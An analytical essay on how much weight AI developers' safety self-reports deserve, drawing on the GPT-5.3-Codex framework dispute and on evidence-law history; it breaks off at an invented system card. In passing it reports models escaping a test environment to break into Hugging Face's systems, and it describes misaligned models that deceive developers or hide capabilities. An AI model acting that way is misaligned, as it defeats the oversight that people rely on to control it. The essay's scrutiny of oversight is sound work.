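# Whether AI developers' self-reports about their safety commitments count as evidence

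## What do AI developers publish about their safety commitments?

Developers of the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, publish their own safety rules and sometimes report how well they have followed them. A safety commitment is a stated promise to do, or not do, something for the sake of safety, whether or not a law enforces it. A self-report is a developer's published statement about its safety rules or about whether it follows them. Regulators, customers and journalists rely on self-reports because the models, test logs and meeting minutes stay inside the company. The company also benefits when readers believe its statements, so it is reasonable to question their value as evidence.

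In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, without safeguards required by OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. In that document, the company names dangerous capabilities and sets out what it will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the model was the first to reach the framework's "High" risk category for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, the framework requires protections at that level against a misaligned model, one that might deceive its developers, sabotage safety research or hide what it can do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply that the model had "completed our full testing and governance process". OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra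 safeguards only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The company's proxy tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy.

The California Attorney General's office, which can enforce the state's AI safety law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If one of its lawyers had to decide from public documents alone whether to believe the spokesperson, she could consult the framework and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards published with the model. In the card, OpenAI calls its own framework's wording "ambiguous" and says that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and that its monitoring of internal use fell short of what a formal report on safeguards would need. OpenAI also reports there that staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,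 a US government testing body, saw the model keep making progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. This is in some tension with the denial of autonomy, although the testers were assessing cyber skill, not independence. The public documents do not include the record of what OpenAI's internal reviewers saw and why they agreed.

### The documents and who controls them

The earliest documents still in use came out of deals with governments. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of 2023 lists eight promises. Companies agreed to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), with outside experts taking part; share information about risks with each other and with governments; protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model; reward outsiders who report flaws; develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images; report publicly on what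 their models can and cannot do; prioritise research on societal risks; and build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

The most relevant commitment is to publish a report on every significant new public release, covering safety evaluations, important limitations and the results of adversarial testing. It applies only to models more powerful overall than the company's current best, and it lets companies withhold findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish. The White House published the text, and each company chose whether to sign. The text contains no amendment procedure and names no one to check compliance. The companies intend the commitments to lapse once regulation covers substantially the same issues.

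In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several continents signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, an entry in AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI policy, lists three outcomes the companies are to achieve: sound risk management, accountability for risk, and openness toward outsiders, including governments. The main new element was the safety framework. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, developers without a framework would publish one before the next summit, in France, and explain in it how they would measure the risks of their most advanced models. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical survey written from the Midas Project's perspective, describes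 the core of the promise as tiers of risk, with specific countermeasures that a company applies once a model reaches a tier. The governments let the companies write their own frameworks and therefore choose their own tiers.

Each of the large developers now has its own safety framework, under a different name. Anthropic calls its document the Responsible Scaling Policy, Google has a Frontier Safety Framework, and xAI has a Risk Management Framework. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is unusually clear about who decides. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results for each covered model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and chair, makes every final decision, and may decide without the group. A committee of the board can review those decisions, and the board may reverse them. The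 advisory group also recommends changes to the framework, and the leadership decides whether to adopt them.

A framework is a standing document, whereas a system card accompanies one model. The company writes both. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each dangerous capability it tracks and its reasons for deploying, but it reserves the right to redact or summarise. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex includes some unflattering results. Red-teamers found six complete universal jailbreaks (tricks that reliably get a model past its safeguards, whatever the request) and 132 cases in which an automated monitor missed content it should have blocked. Anthropic also issues Risk Reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its models. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions several reviews of these reports by METR, a nonprofit that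 evaluates frontier models.

The newest documents are written for regulators. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU's code of practice places similar duties on its signatories. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document for complying with both, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company's legal department oversees updates, and material changes go before a board committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. OpenAI commits to publishing those changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. Its Preparedness Framework remains in force, covers practices that go beyond the law, and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic has a comparable pair of documents, so a statement that either company complies with its framework could refer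 to more than one document. Gallagher alleges that Anthropic's compliance document is much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Internal safety agreements

Many of the rules and pledges that govern a model's release do not appear in these papers. This report calls them "internal safety agreements". A company makes them with its own staff or with a partner, and outsiders usually know them only from the company's description.

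Sign-off boards are the most familiar kind of safety commitment. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a safety review that must take place before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before its public release. The review's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but a reader cannot tell how often that happens.

Pledges of staff or computing power are even harder to track. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was devoting more computing resources to understanding how its systems reason and act, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives no amount. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives a figure for a different item, the company's new monitoring, which adds about 20% in computing overhead. Outsiders can't measure that overhead,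 and even if they could, they would still need to know what OpenAI counts as monitoring.

Release rules agreed with partners are a partial exception, because the partner can also disclose them. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, and one of them, the testing organisation Apollo Research, published its terms. The terms, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, bar Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

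Anthropic gave two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, but readers must still take the company's word about the unpublished material unless an evaluator has examined it.

### Four kinds of claim

A self-report usually contains more than one claim. The spokesperson's reply about GPT-5.3-Codex and the system card together contain four kinds of claim, and evidence for one kind may not support another.

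The claim that a rule exists is the easiest to check, provided the rule is public, because anyone can read it and keep a dated copy. As Gallagher describes it, xAI's August 2025 framework contains a precise rule of the kind that is easiest to check. The company may not deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Looser wording leaves more room for disagreement about what a rule means. Nobody disputed that the Preparedness Framework contained a rule about High capability, but people disagreed about what it required. If a rule is in an internal safety agreement, readers can't see the text at all.

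"Completed our full testing and governance process" is a claim that the company followed its rule in a past case. Supporting it would require records made at the time, such as the reports on capabilities and safeguards that go to the Safety Advisory Group and the group's own reasoning. OpenAI undertakes to document the reports and reasoning internally, and employees may ask for a summary. Supporting the claim would also require an agreed reading of the rule. The framework's appendix somewhat supports OpenAI on this point, because it lists a model's lack of autonomy among the grounds for treating the misalignment risk as under control. But the appendix suggests an evaluation of long-range autonomy as evidence for that ground, and OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no robust one.

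Developers also publish test results. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench, a public benchmark in which a model tries to exploit real flaws in web applications, against 87% for the previous Codex model. A claim like this needs a published method and, ideally, someone else who can repeat the test. The system card describes much of the method and discloses that OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges. An exact repeat would still be difficult, because OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which may not be the version customers get. Google disclosed less in February 2026, when it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. Asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson told the Midas Project that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch,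 but did not provide the tests or the scores.

Even an accurate benchmark score may show less about a model's capabilities than it seems to. OpenAI used TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, as one of its proxies for long-range autonomy. The company could report that score accurately and still be wrong about the model's autonomy.

Promises about the future are different because no record can confirm them when a company makes them. OpenAI promised in the system card to make its wording more explicit in later versions of the framework. It has made a much larger promise about "Critical", the top level of danger, at which it has pledged to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The relevant evidence is how the company has treated earlier promises, whether it is in a position to keep this one, and what it would lose by backing out. It also matters that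 the company can amend the framework. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting it just as its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

Some evaluators have begun to check developers' safety claims individually. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside assessors with access to a company's systems try to verify or falsify these claims and publish what they find.

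### Trust, discount or exclude

The lawyer in California could trust any one of these claims and act as though it were true. She could instead discount it, giving it some weight but less than she would give the same claim from a party with nothing to gain. Or she could exclude it and decide on the other evidence alone.

Excluding a claim is different from disbelieving it. If she sets aside OpenAI's statement that the model lacks long-range autonomy, she returns to what she believed before the spokesperson replied, rather than concluding that the model has that autonomy.

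A reader also doesn't have to treat every claim from one company the same way. She might trust OpenAI's admission that it had no robust autonomy test, discount its experts' judgment that the model was not autonomous, and exclude the assurance about the "full" process because she can't assess it. Another reader could sort these claims differently. But rejecting the whole system card would also mean rejecting its reports of the six jailbreaks and the 132 missed blocks, which the public knows about because OpenAI disclosed them.

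How much to discount a company's report depends partly on why it might be misleading. The company may be insincere, either publishing something it does not believe or wording a true statement to mislead. It may also believe what it publishes and be mistaken. The public documents do not establish that OpenAI's denial of autonomy was insincere. Proxy tests could easily have led to an honest mistake, and OpenAI itself treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

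In July 2026, two newer OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, reportedly working on their own for days. The founder of the Midas Project asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about whether the models had reached the Critical level, and promised a technical report after its review (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). The breach is strong evidence that those models could act independently for long stretches, but it is weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, and almost no evidence of what OpenAI's staff believed in February.

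In practice, lying and honest error can be hard to tell apart. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher, who quotes him, adds that Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Still, people under that kind of pressure may come to sincerely believe the convenient answer. Fines for false statements might deter a company from lying, but they do little for a team that needs a better test because its current one measures the wrong thing.

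## Should an interested party's word be excluded or weighed?

From the seventeenth century until the middle of the nineteenth, English common law barred interested witnesses, meaning people who stood to gain or lose by the outcome of a case. The rule often excluded the person who knew most about the disputed event. Judges ruled on admissibility, which is whether a court may hear a piece of evidence at all, so they never considered its weight, which is how much it should influence the decision. Parliament abolished the bar in two steps, in 1843 and 1851, and American states followed. Lawyers now treat a stake in the case as a reason for caution, and readers of OpenAI's or Anthropic's self-reports might want to do the same. But courts kept other protections against lying when they gave up exclusion, and most of those protections don't apply to a company's self-report.

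### The witness with a shilling at stake

Popper's *History and Development of the Accused's Right to Testify* traces the bar on testimony from interested parties to a fear of perjury. Courts had barred the parties in civil suits from testifying by the end of the sixteenth century, and in the seventeenth they extended the bar to other people with a stake in the outcome. They came to apply the same reasoning to criminal defendants, who they assumed would lie from fear of punishment whether they were guilty or innocent. One odd result was that a prosecutor who wanted one of several jointly charged defendants to testify against the rest first had to drop the case against him. Courts then accepted his testimony, even though the prosecution had just done him an enormous favour.

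By 1842 senior judges wanted to abolish the rule that barred interested witnesses from testifying. On 8 March Lord Denman, the Lord Chief Justice, asked the House of Lords to support a bill that would let these witnesses testify and leave juries to decide how much weight to give their evidence. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he complained that judges disliked the rule enough to evade it, and that the evasions had caused doubt, delay and enormous expense.

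The Lord Chancellor supported him with an example. If an old man with a large estate brought a lawsuit, his only child, a son, could testify for him, even though the son would almost certainly inherit an estate worth £20,000 or £30,000 a year. Yet a witness with one shilling directly at stake could not testify, because the law barred witnesses only for an interest that was already certain, not for an expectation, however strong. Insurance cases were just as strange. If a dozen insurers had signed the same policy and the customer sued one of them, the other eleven could testify, although the result would obviously affect them too.

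Any formal test of who is "interested" will probably miss some of the people with the strongest motives. A reader who excluded AI companies' self-reports but accepted every outside evaluator's word would be applying such a test, since an evaluator hoping for another contract also has a motive to favor the company.

The Lord Chancellor also mentioned that the courts already made an exception for criminals who testified against their accomplices. The jury heard such a witness, and the judge warned them that they could not safely rely on him unless other testimony supported him on some material fact. The Lord Chancellor asked why the courts should not apply this principle more widely.

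Lord Campbell agreed about ordinary witnesses but not about the parties to the suit, whom Denman's bill still excluded. He had sometimes questioned the parties when he was an arbitrator, and had regretted it every time. He told the Lords that people swearing for themselves "too often forgot what was right and wrong", that their passions were inflamed, and that they stated whatever served them best. He seems to have meant something less deliberate than fraud. These parties sound rather like AI company staff under the pressure that Karnofsky described.

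### Why Parliament changed the rule

Denman and his allies drew on arguments that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham had published fifteen years earlier in *Rationale of judicial evidence, specially applied to English practice* (1827). Bentham held that a court should exclude evidence only when the delay and expense of getting it would probably outweigh its value. In a passage that Popper reprints, he grants that an interested witness has a motive to lie but denies that a lie must follow. If it did, he argues, courts ought not to hear anybody. To suppose that any interest, however small, is enough to produce a lie is, for Bentham, like supposing that "any horse, or dog, or flea" could set a waggon running at the pace of a mail coach. He thinks whether a witness lies depends on the balance between the forces pushing him towards a lie and the forces restraining him.

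This argument works well against automatically excluding an interested party's word, but it gives no reason to believe a particular witness. That depends on how strong the witness's motive to mislead is compared with whatever restrains it, and both vary from case to case. An AI developer with a major release at stake has a strong motive, so whether it misleads depends on how strong the restraints are.

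Denman's reform became law the following year as the UK Parliament's *Evidence Act 1843*. The Act stated in its preamble that the existing bars on testimony often obstructed the "Inquiry after Truth", and it let whoever decided the case judge the witnesses' credibility. It still barred the parties and their spouses from testifying.

Lord Brougham, who had supported Denman in 1842, introduced a bill to admit the parties as well. By the time the Lords debated it on 11 April 1851, he had evidence from the county courts, which heard claims of up to £50. Hansard records that these courts had let parties testify for four years, in more than 1.8 million cases. A law reform society had asked the 46 county court judges how the practice was working. One thought it harmful, and two opposed extending it to all courts. Judge Addison reported that defendants had disputed the whole claim in only 64 of ten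 or eleven hundred cases, and had won 27 of those. Brougham took this as a sign that most defences were honest.

The figures are weaker evidence than he claimed. The judges could count only the lies they noticed, so a defendant who lied well would have been among the 27 winners. Still, the judges had watched parties testify in open court day after day, and almost none of them regretted it as Campbell did.

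The new Lord Chancellor had doubts. He said that the people who know most about a transaction also have the greatest interest in misrepresenting it, and that in his experience no seasoned arbitrator would examine them. He added that a clever witness could reconcile his inconsistencies in front of a jury, while a slow and honest man became confused and looked guilty. Brougham had already answered the point about arbitrators in his opening speech, arguing that a man might lie boldly in a private room yet shrink from it in open court, before a judge, a jury and the public, where the other side could cross-examine him. By this time Campbell thought that the experiment with interested witnesses had "succeeded so admirably" that he was ready to go further, though he still hesitated over letting parties testify in their own favour.

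The bill became law later that year. The *Evidence Act, 1851*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, made the parties "competent and compellable" to give evidence for either side. A party could now testify in his own case, and his opponent could force him to testify.

### What American law kept

Michigan was the first American state to follow, in 1846, and most of the others did within about a decade. In federal courts, under Rule 601 of the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence*, every person is now competent to be a witness unless the rules provide otherwise. The committee that drafted the rule explained in a note that it was abolishing interest as a ground for disqualification, but it also called interest "highly relevant to credibility", so a jury hears both the testimony and what the witness stands to gain.

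Part of the old bar on testimony from interested parties survives in state law. Dead Man's Acts typically stop a person with a claim against a dead person's estate from testifying about dealings with the deceased. The committee that drafted the Federal Rules of Evidence rejected them, but Congress amended Rule 601 so that federal courts follow state law on who may testify when state law governs the claim.

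The Advisory Committee on Evidence's *Memorandum No. 14*, an early drafting paper for the federal rules, explained the reasoning behind these acts and counted 36 jurisdictions with such a law. The original bar was based on the assumption that interested people would lie. The Dead Man's Acts are based on a narrower assumption, that interested people will lie if nobody can contradict them, and here the only person who could is dead. The memorandum was critical of this reasoning. It reported wide agreement that the acts defeat honest claims far more often than they deter liars, although it relied on commentators' opinions and gave no count of cases. It also noted that no state that had repealed its act had brought it back.

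Texas has a milder version. Under Rule 601 of the Texas Rules of Evidence, a party to certain lawsuits involving an estate may not testify about what the dead person said. The ban lifts if the opposing side calls the party to testify about the statement, or if there is corroboration, meaning support from a source independent of the party. The corroboration requirement resembles the warning about accomplices, except that in Texas the jury never hears an unsupported claim.

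A company's account of its own internal review is somewhat like a survivor's account of a private conversation. When OpenAI's spokesperson announced that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed the full testing and governance process, the people best able to contradict the claim were OpenAI's own staff. The parallel is imperfect because the staff are alive and could speak up, but people outside the company heard only one side.

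American judges also have to deal with interested witnesses when they decide whether a case needs a jury. The leading decision concerns Roger Reeves, whose employer, a maker of toilet seats, fired him at 57 after 40 years, supposedly for keeping careless attendance records. Waxman, Underwood and colleagues describe how he disputed that explanation at trial in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc*, the US government's brief supporting him. He testified that a manager had blamed him for an error over two days' pay for one employee, and showed that he had been in hospital on both days. The jury found for Reeves, an appeals court overturned the verdict, and the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court.

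In *Reeves v Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court set out what evidence a judge may consider when one side, the moving party, asks to win as a matter of law. The judge must disregard any evidence in the moving party's favour that a jury would be free to disbelieve. The moving party can still rely on evidence that nobody has contradicted or discredited, "at least to the extent that" it comes from disinterested witnesses. Read strictly, this means that a company can use an employee's word to help persuade a jury, but not to keep the case from a jury.

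Many lower courts read *Reeves* more loosely. In *Mauldin v. Driscoll* (2025), a supervisor at an Army ammunition plant had been passed over for promotion. Three interviewers had each given her the lowest score, and they explained their reasons in statements made for the lawsuit. She argued that *Reeves* required the judge to ignore these statements and the testimony of the official who had made the choice. The Tenth Circuit held that a judge may consider evidence from interested witnesses if it is uncontradicted and unimpeached, and it cited decisions from six other federal circuits that had reached the same conclusion. The words "at least" in the Supreme Court's opinion leave some room for this reading.

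In discrimination cases without direct evidence, courts weigh the employer's word mainly because the employer has to offer a lawful reason for what it did, and nearly everyone who knows the reason works there. The employer does not have to prove the reason at that stage, and the employee then gets a chance to show that it is a pretext. She has also had discovery, the pretrial stage when each side can demand documents and question the other's witnesses. If a claim is still uncontradicted after that, the lack of contradiction is some evidence that it is true. A claim in a system card may be uncontradicted only because nobody outside the company has had the means to check it.

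### A report that nobody can cross-examine

In the Lords debates, the nearest thing to a company's self-report is the affidavit, a written statement sworn in private. Courts had accepted affidavits from the parties while refusing to hear the same people in person, and Brougham thought they had it backwards. He said that a professional adviser drafted the statement in secret to fit the client's case. Even an honest client with a scrupulous adviser would choose his facts, and people of average candour "will not tell the whole truth, even should they tell nothing but the truth", because they would leave out whatever hurt them.

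A system card has much the same weakness, and nobody swears to it. (Whether a court would admit one at all is partly a question of hearsay, the law on statements made outside the hearing and offered to prove that what they say is true.)

Bentham, in *The Works, Volume VI* (1843), lists safeguards that help keep testimony honest, including punishment, shame, questioning, counter-evidence, writing and publicity. A published report does reasonably well on some of these, since it is written and public, and critics such as the Midas Project can answer it if they can find the evidence. Shame has some effect too, though it acts less directly on a company than on a tradesman who lies in front of his neighbours. Punishment depends on which statute, if any, covers the statement. The report is not made under oath, but Bentham would not have minded, because he classed oaths, along with exclusion itself,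 as "false" securities.

The serious loss when a company makes its claims outside court is cross-examination. A lawyer cross-examining OpenAI's spokesperson could have asked who had judged GPT-5.3-Codex not to be autonomous, what those people had seen, whether any of their colleagues disagreed, and whether the spokesperson knew any of this firsthand. Federal Rule 602 requires evidence that a witness has personal knowledge of the matter, whereas a company's press statement need not identify anyone who has it. A party in court also can't choose which questions to answer, as OpenAI could when it left specific questions unanswered after the Hugging Face breach.

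Detailed self-reports are easier to test than vague ones, even without a cross-examiner. Brougham pointed out that a long and detailed story is riskier for a liar than a short one, because listeners can compare its parts with one another and with other evidence. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex was detailed enough that critics could compare OpenAI's admission about its autonomy tests with its denial of autonomy. The spokesperson's remark about the "full" process gave them almost nothing to check, so it deserves less weight than the card.

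### Weighing without a courtroom

Someone who wanted to exclude self-reports altogether could cite the reformers' own arguments. Brougham argued that a public trial would restrain interested people or expose them, not that they were honest. When his opponents brought up the bad experiences of arbitrators, he replied that arbitrators sat in private. That reply can't be used to defend self-reports, because they aren't tested at a public trial. Someone reading a system card is in a worse position than Campbell, who could at least question the parties in front of him. The Dead Man's Acts also seem to support exclusion, because they stop an interested person from testifying when the testimony would be hardest to contradict.

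This is a good argument for giving such reports much less weight than sworn testimony, but it does not justify excluding them. Bentham's point about motives also holds outside a courtroom. Weaker restraints make a false report more likely but not certain, and the likelihood varies from claim to claim, which a blanket rule cannot reflect. Exclusion would also hurt a developer that had followed its own rules but had no outside check to point to yet, just as a Dead Man's Act hurts an honest claimant whose testimony it bars.

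A rule excluding self-reports might benefit a dishonest developer. In *Reeves*, the justices held that a jury may infer from an employer's false explanation that the employer is covering something up. A reader can draw a similar inference from a false safety report, but only if she treats the report as evidence.

A judge can keep a statement from the jury, but a lawyer reading a system card has already read the sentence she is thinking of excluding. A court also has to reach a decision on a fixed record, and the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is poor. A customer, a journalist or an official considering whether to open an inquiry can believe something with 60% confidence and change her mind next month, which makes it easier to give a doubtful report some weight. But she usually cannot compel an answer, and no opposing lawyer has the job of finding out what the company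 left out, so she is more likely to get the weight wrong.

The old warning about accomplices suits her position fairly well. She can let the company's word shift her confidence but refuse to rest an important decision on it until independent evidence supports it on a material point. How much support she needs depends on the decision. A journalist can print the spokesperson's claim as a claim. The lawyer in the California Attorney General's office could reasonably let OpenAI's denial of autonomy influence which records she asked for first. If she closed the file because of that denial, she would be giving an unsworn and unquestioned statement an effect that even an interested witness's sworn testimony does not have under the strict reading of *Reeves*.

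## Which parts of a company's own documents deserve more weight?

Suppose a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex reached an American federal court, and each side wanted to show the jury OpenAI's system card. OpenAI's opponent could do so quite easily, but OpenAI would struggle to use the card as proof of its own good conduct unless it found an exception to the hearsay rule. The words would be the same in either case, so the difference can't depend on how true they are. Courts no longer bar people from testifying because they have a stake in the outcome, but judges still sort out-of-court statements by who offers them, why they were made, and how far they went against the speaker's interests. The last two criteria are also useful to someone reading a system card outside court.

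### The same words, offered by different sides

Under Rule 801(c) of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence, a statement is hearsay if the speaker made it outside the current trial and a party offers it to prove that what it asserts is true. If OpenAI offered a system card to prove that it had tested its model properly, the card would fit that definition. The card would not be hearsay if the only question were whether OpenAI had published it, because nobody would need to believe its contents.

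The drafting committee explained the rule in notes reprinted in the United States Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013). Ideally, a witness testifies in person, under oath and subject to cross-examination, which should expose faults in her perception, memory or account. But when the choice is between imperfect evidence and none, the committee wrote, "only clear folly" would dictate rejecting all imperfect evidence.

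Under Rule 801(d)(2), however, a party's statement is not hearsay when its opponent offers it. The rule covers a party's own words, statements it adopted as true or authorised someone to make, and statements by employees about matters within their jobs. OpenAI's opponent could therefore use the system card, the spokesperson's remark about the "full" process, or an engineer's message to a colleague. The committee noted that a party's books can be used against it whether or not it meant outsiders to see them.

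The official justification for this asymmetry is fairness between adversaries. The committee required "no guarantee of trustworthiness" and attributed the rule to the adversary system. Park's *The Rationale of Personal Admissions* collects the arguments behind that explanation. The evidence scholar Edmund Morgan wrote that a party can hardly object that he had no chance to cross-examine himself. If OpenAI offered its own card as evidence, the opposing party could fairly object that it had no chance to cross-examine OpenAI.

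Lawyers long called these statements "admissions", which made them sound more reliable than they had to be. The rulemakers dropped the word from the heading in 2011 for this reason. Park borrows an example from the scholar Charles McCormick. A man declares that a promissory note is a forgery, later acquires the note himself, and sues to collect on it. His opponent can use the old remark against him, even though it didn't hurt his interests when he made it.

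Park himself thinks that fairness is too weak a justification. He argues that if these statements were unreliable, a court that admitted them would be risking a wrong verdict to punish a careless remark. He thinks they are usually reliable, because most were against the speaker's interest when made and the speaker can usually testify to explain them. A flat rule also avoids arguments over exceptions. He concedes that he knows of no empirical test of their reliability.

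On either account, the rule admits a statement without anyone checking whether it is reliable. A critic who finds a damaging sentence in a company's report therefore can't cite its admissibility in court as a reason to believe it. But one of Park's arguments applies to company reports too. A party that takes different positions at different times reveals something about how it builds its case, even if the earlier position was the false one. In April, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted an amendment that gives inconsistency more importance in another part of Rule 801. The amendment, due to take effect on 1 December, lets a witness's earlier contradictory statement count as proof whether or not the witness made it under oath.

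### A confession with two stories in it

One exception to the hearsay rule, Rule 804(b)(3), does depend on reliability. It allows a court to hear a statement against interest, meaning one so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it to be true. The statement must damage the speaker's money, property or legal claim, or expose them to civil or criminal liability, so embarrassment alone doesn't qualify. The exception applies only when the speaker is unavailable to testify, and in criminal cases a confession of crime also needs corroborating circumstances.

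The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994) settled how much of a confession this exception covers. A deputy sheriff had stopped Reginald Harris on the highway and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in his rental car. Harris told a federal drug agent that he had got the cocaine from a Cuban in Fort Lauderdale, that it belonged to a man named Williamson, and that he was to leave it in a dumpster that night. As the agent prepared to stage the delivery, Harris retracted the dumpster story. He now said that Williamson had been driving ahead of him in another car, had turned around after the stop, and had driven past the open trunk.

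Harris would not sign a written version, and he refused to testify at Williamson's trial even after prosecutors gave him immunity. The trial judge let the agent repeat what Harris had told him, and Williamson was convicted.

The justices set aside the appeal court's judgment upholding the conviction. They held that the exception covers only the individual remarks that incriminate the speaker, not the rest of the story around them. Justice O'Connor wrote for the Court that mixing a lie with true statements is a very effective way to lie, especially when the true statements hurt the speaker. Harris had done this in his first interview, when he truthfully admitted carrying the cocaine but made up the part about the dumpster.

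O'Connor thought some of the confession would qualify. When Harris said he knew about the cocaine, he gave up his only possible defence. Naming Williamson did him little harm and might even have helped, since minor offenders who help to catch major ones often get shorter sentences. Justice Ginsburg and three colleagues would have excluded everything Harris said, because the police had caught him with the suitcases and even his admissions added little to what they could already prove.

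Harris may have told the truth about Williamson. The luggage bore the initials of Williamson's sister, and the rental agreement listed Williamson as a driver. But the Court reasoned that the believable part of the confession did not support the rest, which needed its own evidence.

Judging each remark separately still requires attention to context. O'Connor gave the example of a man who says he hid a gun in Joe's apartment. He hasn't confessed to a crime, but he has probably helped the police find the murder weapon. Justice Scalia imagined a robber who describes lawfully buying a handgun and leaving his car outside a bank with the keys in the ignition. Those facts are damaging because of what he says next.

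### Running trains and preparing for lawsuits

Companies also keep many records, such as payrolls and delivery notes, that contain no admissions and that nobody wrote to persuade anyone. Courts accept many of these under the business-records exception. The Second Circuit's *Hoffman v. Palmer* (1942) quotes the reasons given by John Henry Wigmore, then the leading American authority on evidence. People who make the same kind of entry every day tend to get it right out of habit. Those who deal with the business will notice a wrong entry, and a clerk who makes one risks trouble with the boss.

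The case arose from a collision between a train and a car at a crossing in West Stockbridge, Massachusetts, on the evening of Christmas Day 1940. The driver, Hoffman, was badly hurt, and his wife died. He sued the railway, alleging that the crew had failed to ring the bell, blow the whistle or show a proper headlight. Two days after the accident, an assistant superintendent had questioned the train's engineer, Harold McDermott, with a state official present. McDermott died before the trial, and the railway offered his signed statement as a business record, arguing that it took such statements regularly.

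Ariens's *A Short History of Hearsay Reform* reprints part of the interview. Asked whether a driver at a little bridge 100 feet from the tracks could see a train and stop in time, McDermott replied, "Yes, sir, if you had any brakes at all." The answer may well have been true, but it put the blame on the driver, and the railway, which was asking the questions, had good reason to welcome it.

The trial judge refused to admit the statement, and the jury found for Hoffman. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the judge in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943). It reasoned that a railway needs payrolls and bills of lading to run its business, whereas an accident statement is mainly useful "in litigating, not in railroading". If being made routinely were enough to make a record admissible, any company could routinely write up its own version of every accident and use it as evidence in court.

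Judge Jerome Frank had reached the same result in the lower court, but he put more weight on motive. He thought the law had always refused business records when the person making them had a powerful reason to misrepresent the facts. Wigmore's reasons for trusting such records, above all the employee's fear of the boss, did not apply to McDermott, because his employer was unlikely to reprimand him for an error that helped it in court. Frank compared the statement to the "protests" that ships' officers file after a disaster. He quoted an old decision's description of these documents, in which "the waves are almost always mountain high, the winds never less than a hurricane".

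He also cited two cases about streetcar conductors' reports. In one, a court accepted a conductor's trip report as evidence of whether a woman had been aboard a particular car. In the other, the same court refused a conductor's accident report, although company rules required him to write it. Both reports were part of the conductors' jobs, but the conductor who wrote the trip report had no lawsuit in mind.

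Ariens recounts that Judge Charles Clark, in dissent, thought a test based on motive left too much to a judge's first reaction, and pointed out that people keep records partly to prevent or settle future disputes. He was right that purposes are often mixed. The current Rule 803(6) accommodates both concerns. A custodian or other qualified witness must show or certify that someone with knowledge supplied the information at or near the time, and that the business kept the record in the course of a regular activity and made a regular practice of doing so. Even then, the judge can exclude the record if the opponent shows that its source, or the method or circumstances of its preparation, "indicate a lack of trustworthiness".

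In court, the opponent has to show why an otherwise qualifying record is untrustworthy. Someone reading a system card usually can't do that, because she has never seen the log or met the person who kept it. It makes more sense for the company to explain how it made the record before she gives it as much weight as a routine record.

### Reading one sentence at a time

These rules suggest a way to read a self-report. The reader takes it sentence by sentence, or in smaller pieces when a sentence makes two claims, and sorts the pieces into three groups. An admission is a statement that would cost the company something substantial if people believed it. A routine operating record is one that staff made at the time to do their work, and that somebody would have noticed if it was wrong. What remains is mostly there to persuade. (Promises about future conduct need a test of their own, since there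 is no past event to check them against.)

A published report is rarely an operating record itself, though it may quote one. Courts handle this problem under Rule 805, which admits "hearsay within hearsay" only if each layer qualifies separately. A figure in a system card has at least two layers, the log that recorded it and the company's decision to publish it. The log may be accurate even if the company chose the most flattering week.

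Here is an invented system card for Tarn-4, a model from an equally invented developer called Tarn:

1. Tarn-4 is the safest model we have ever built.
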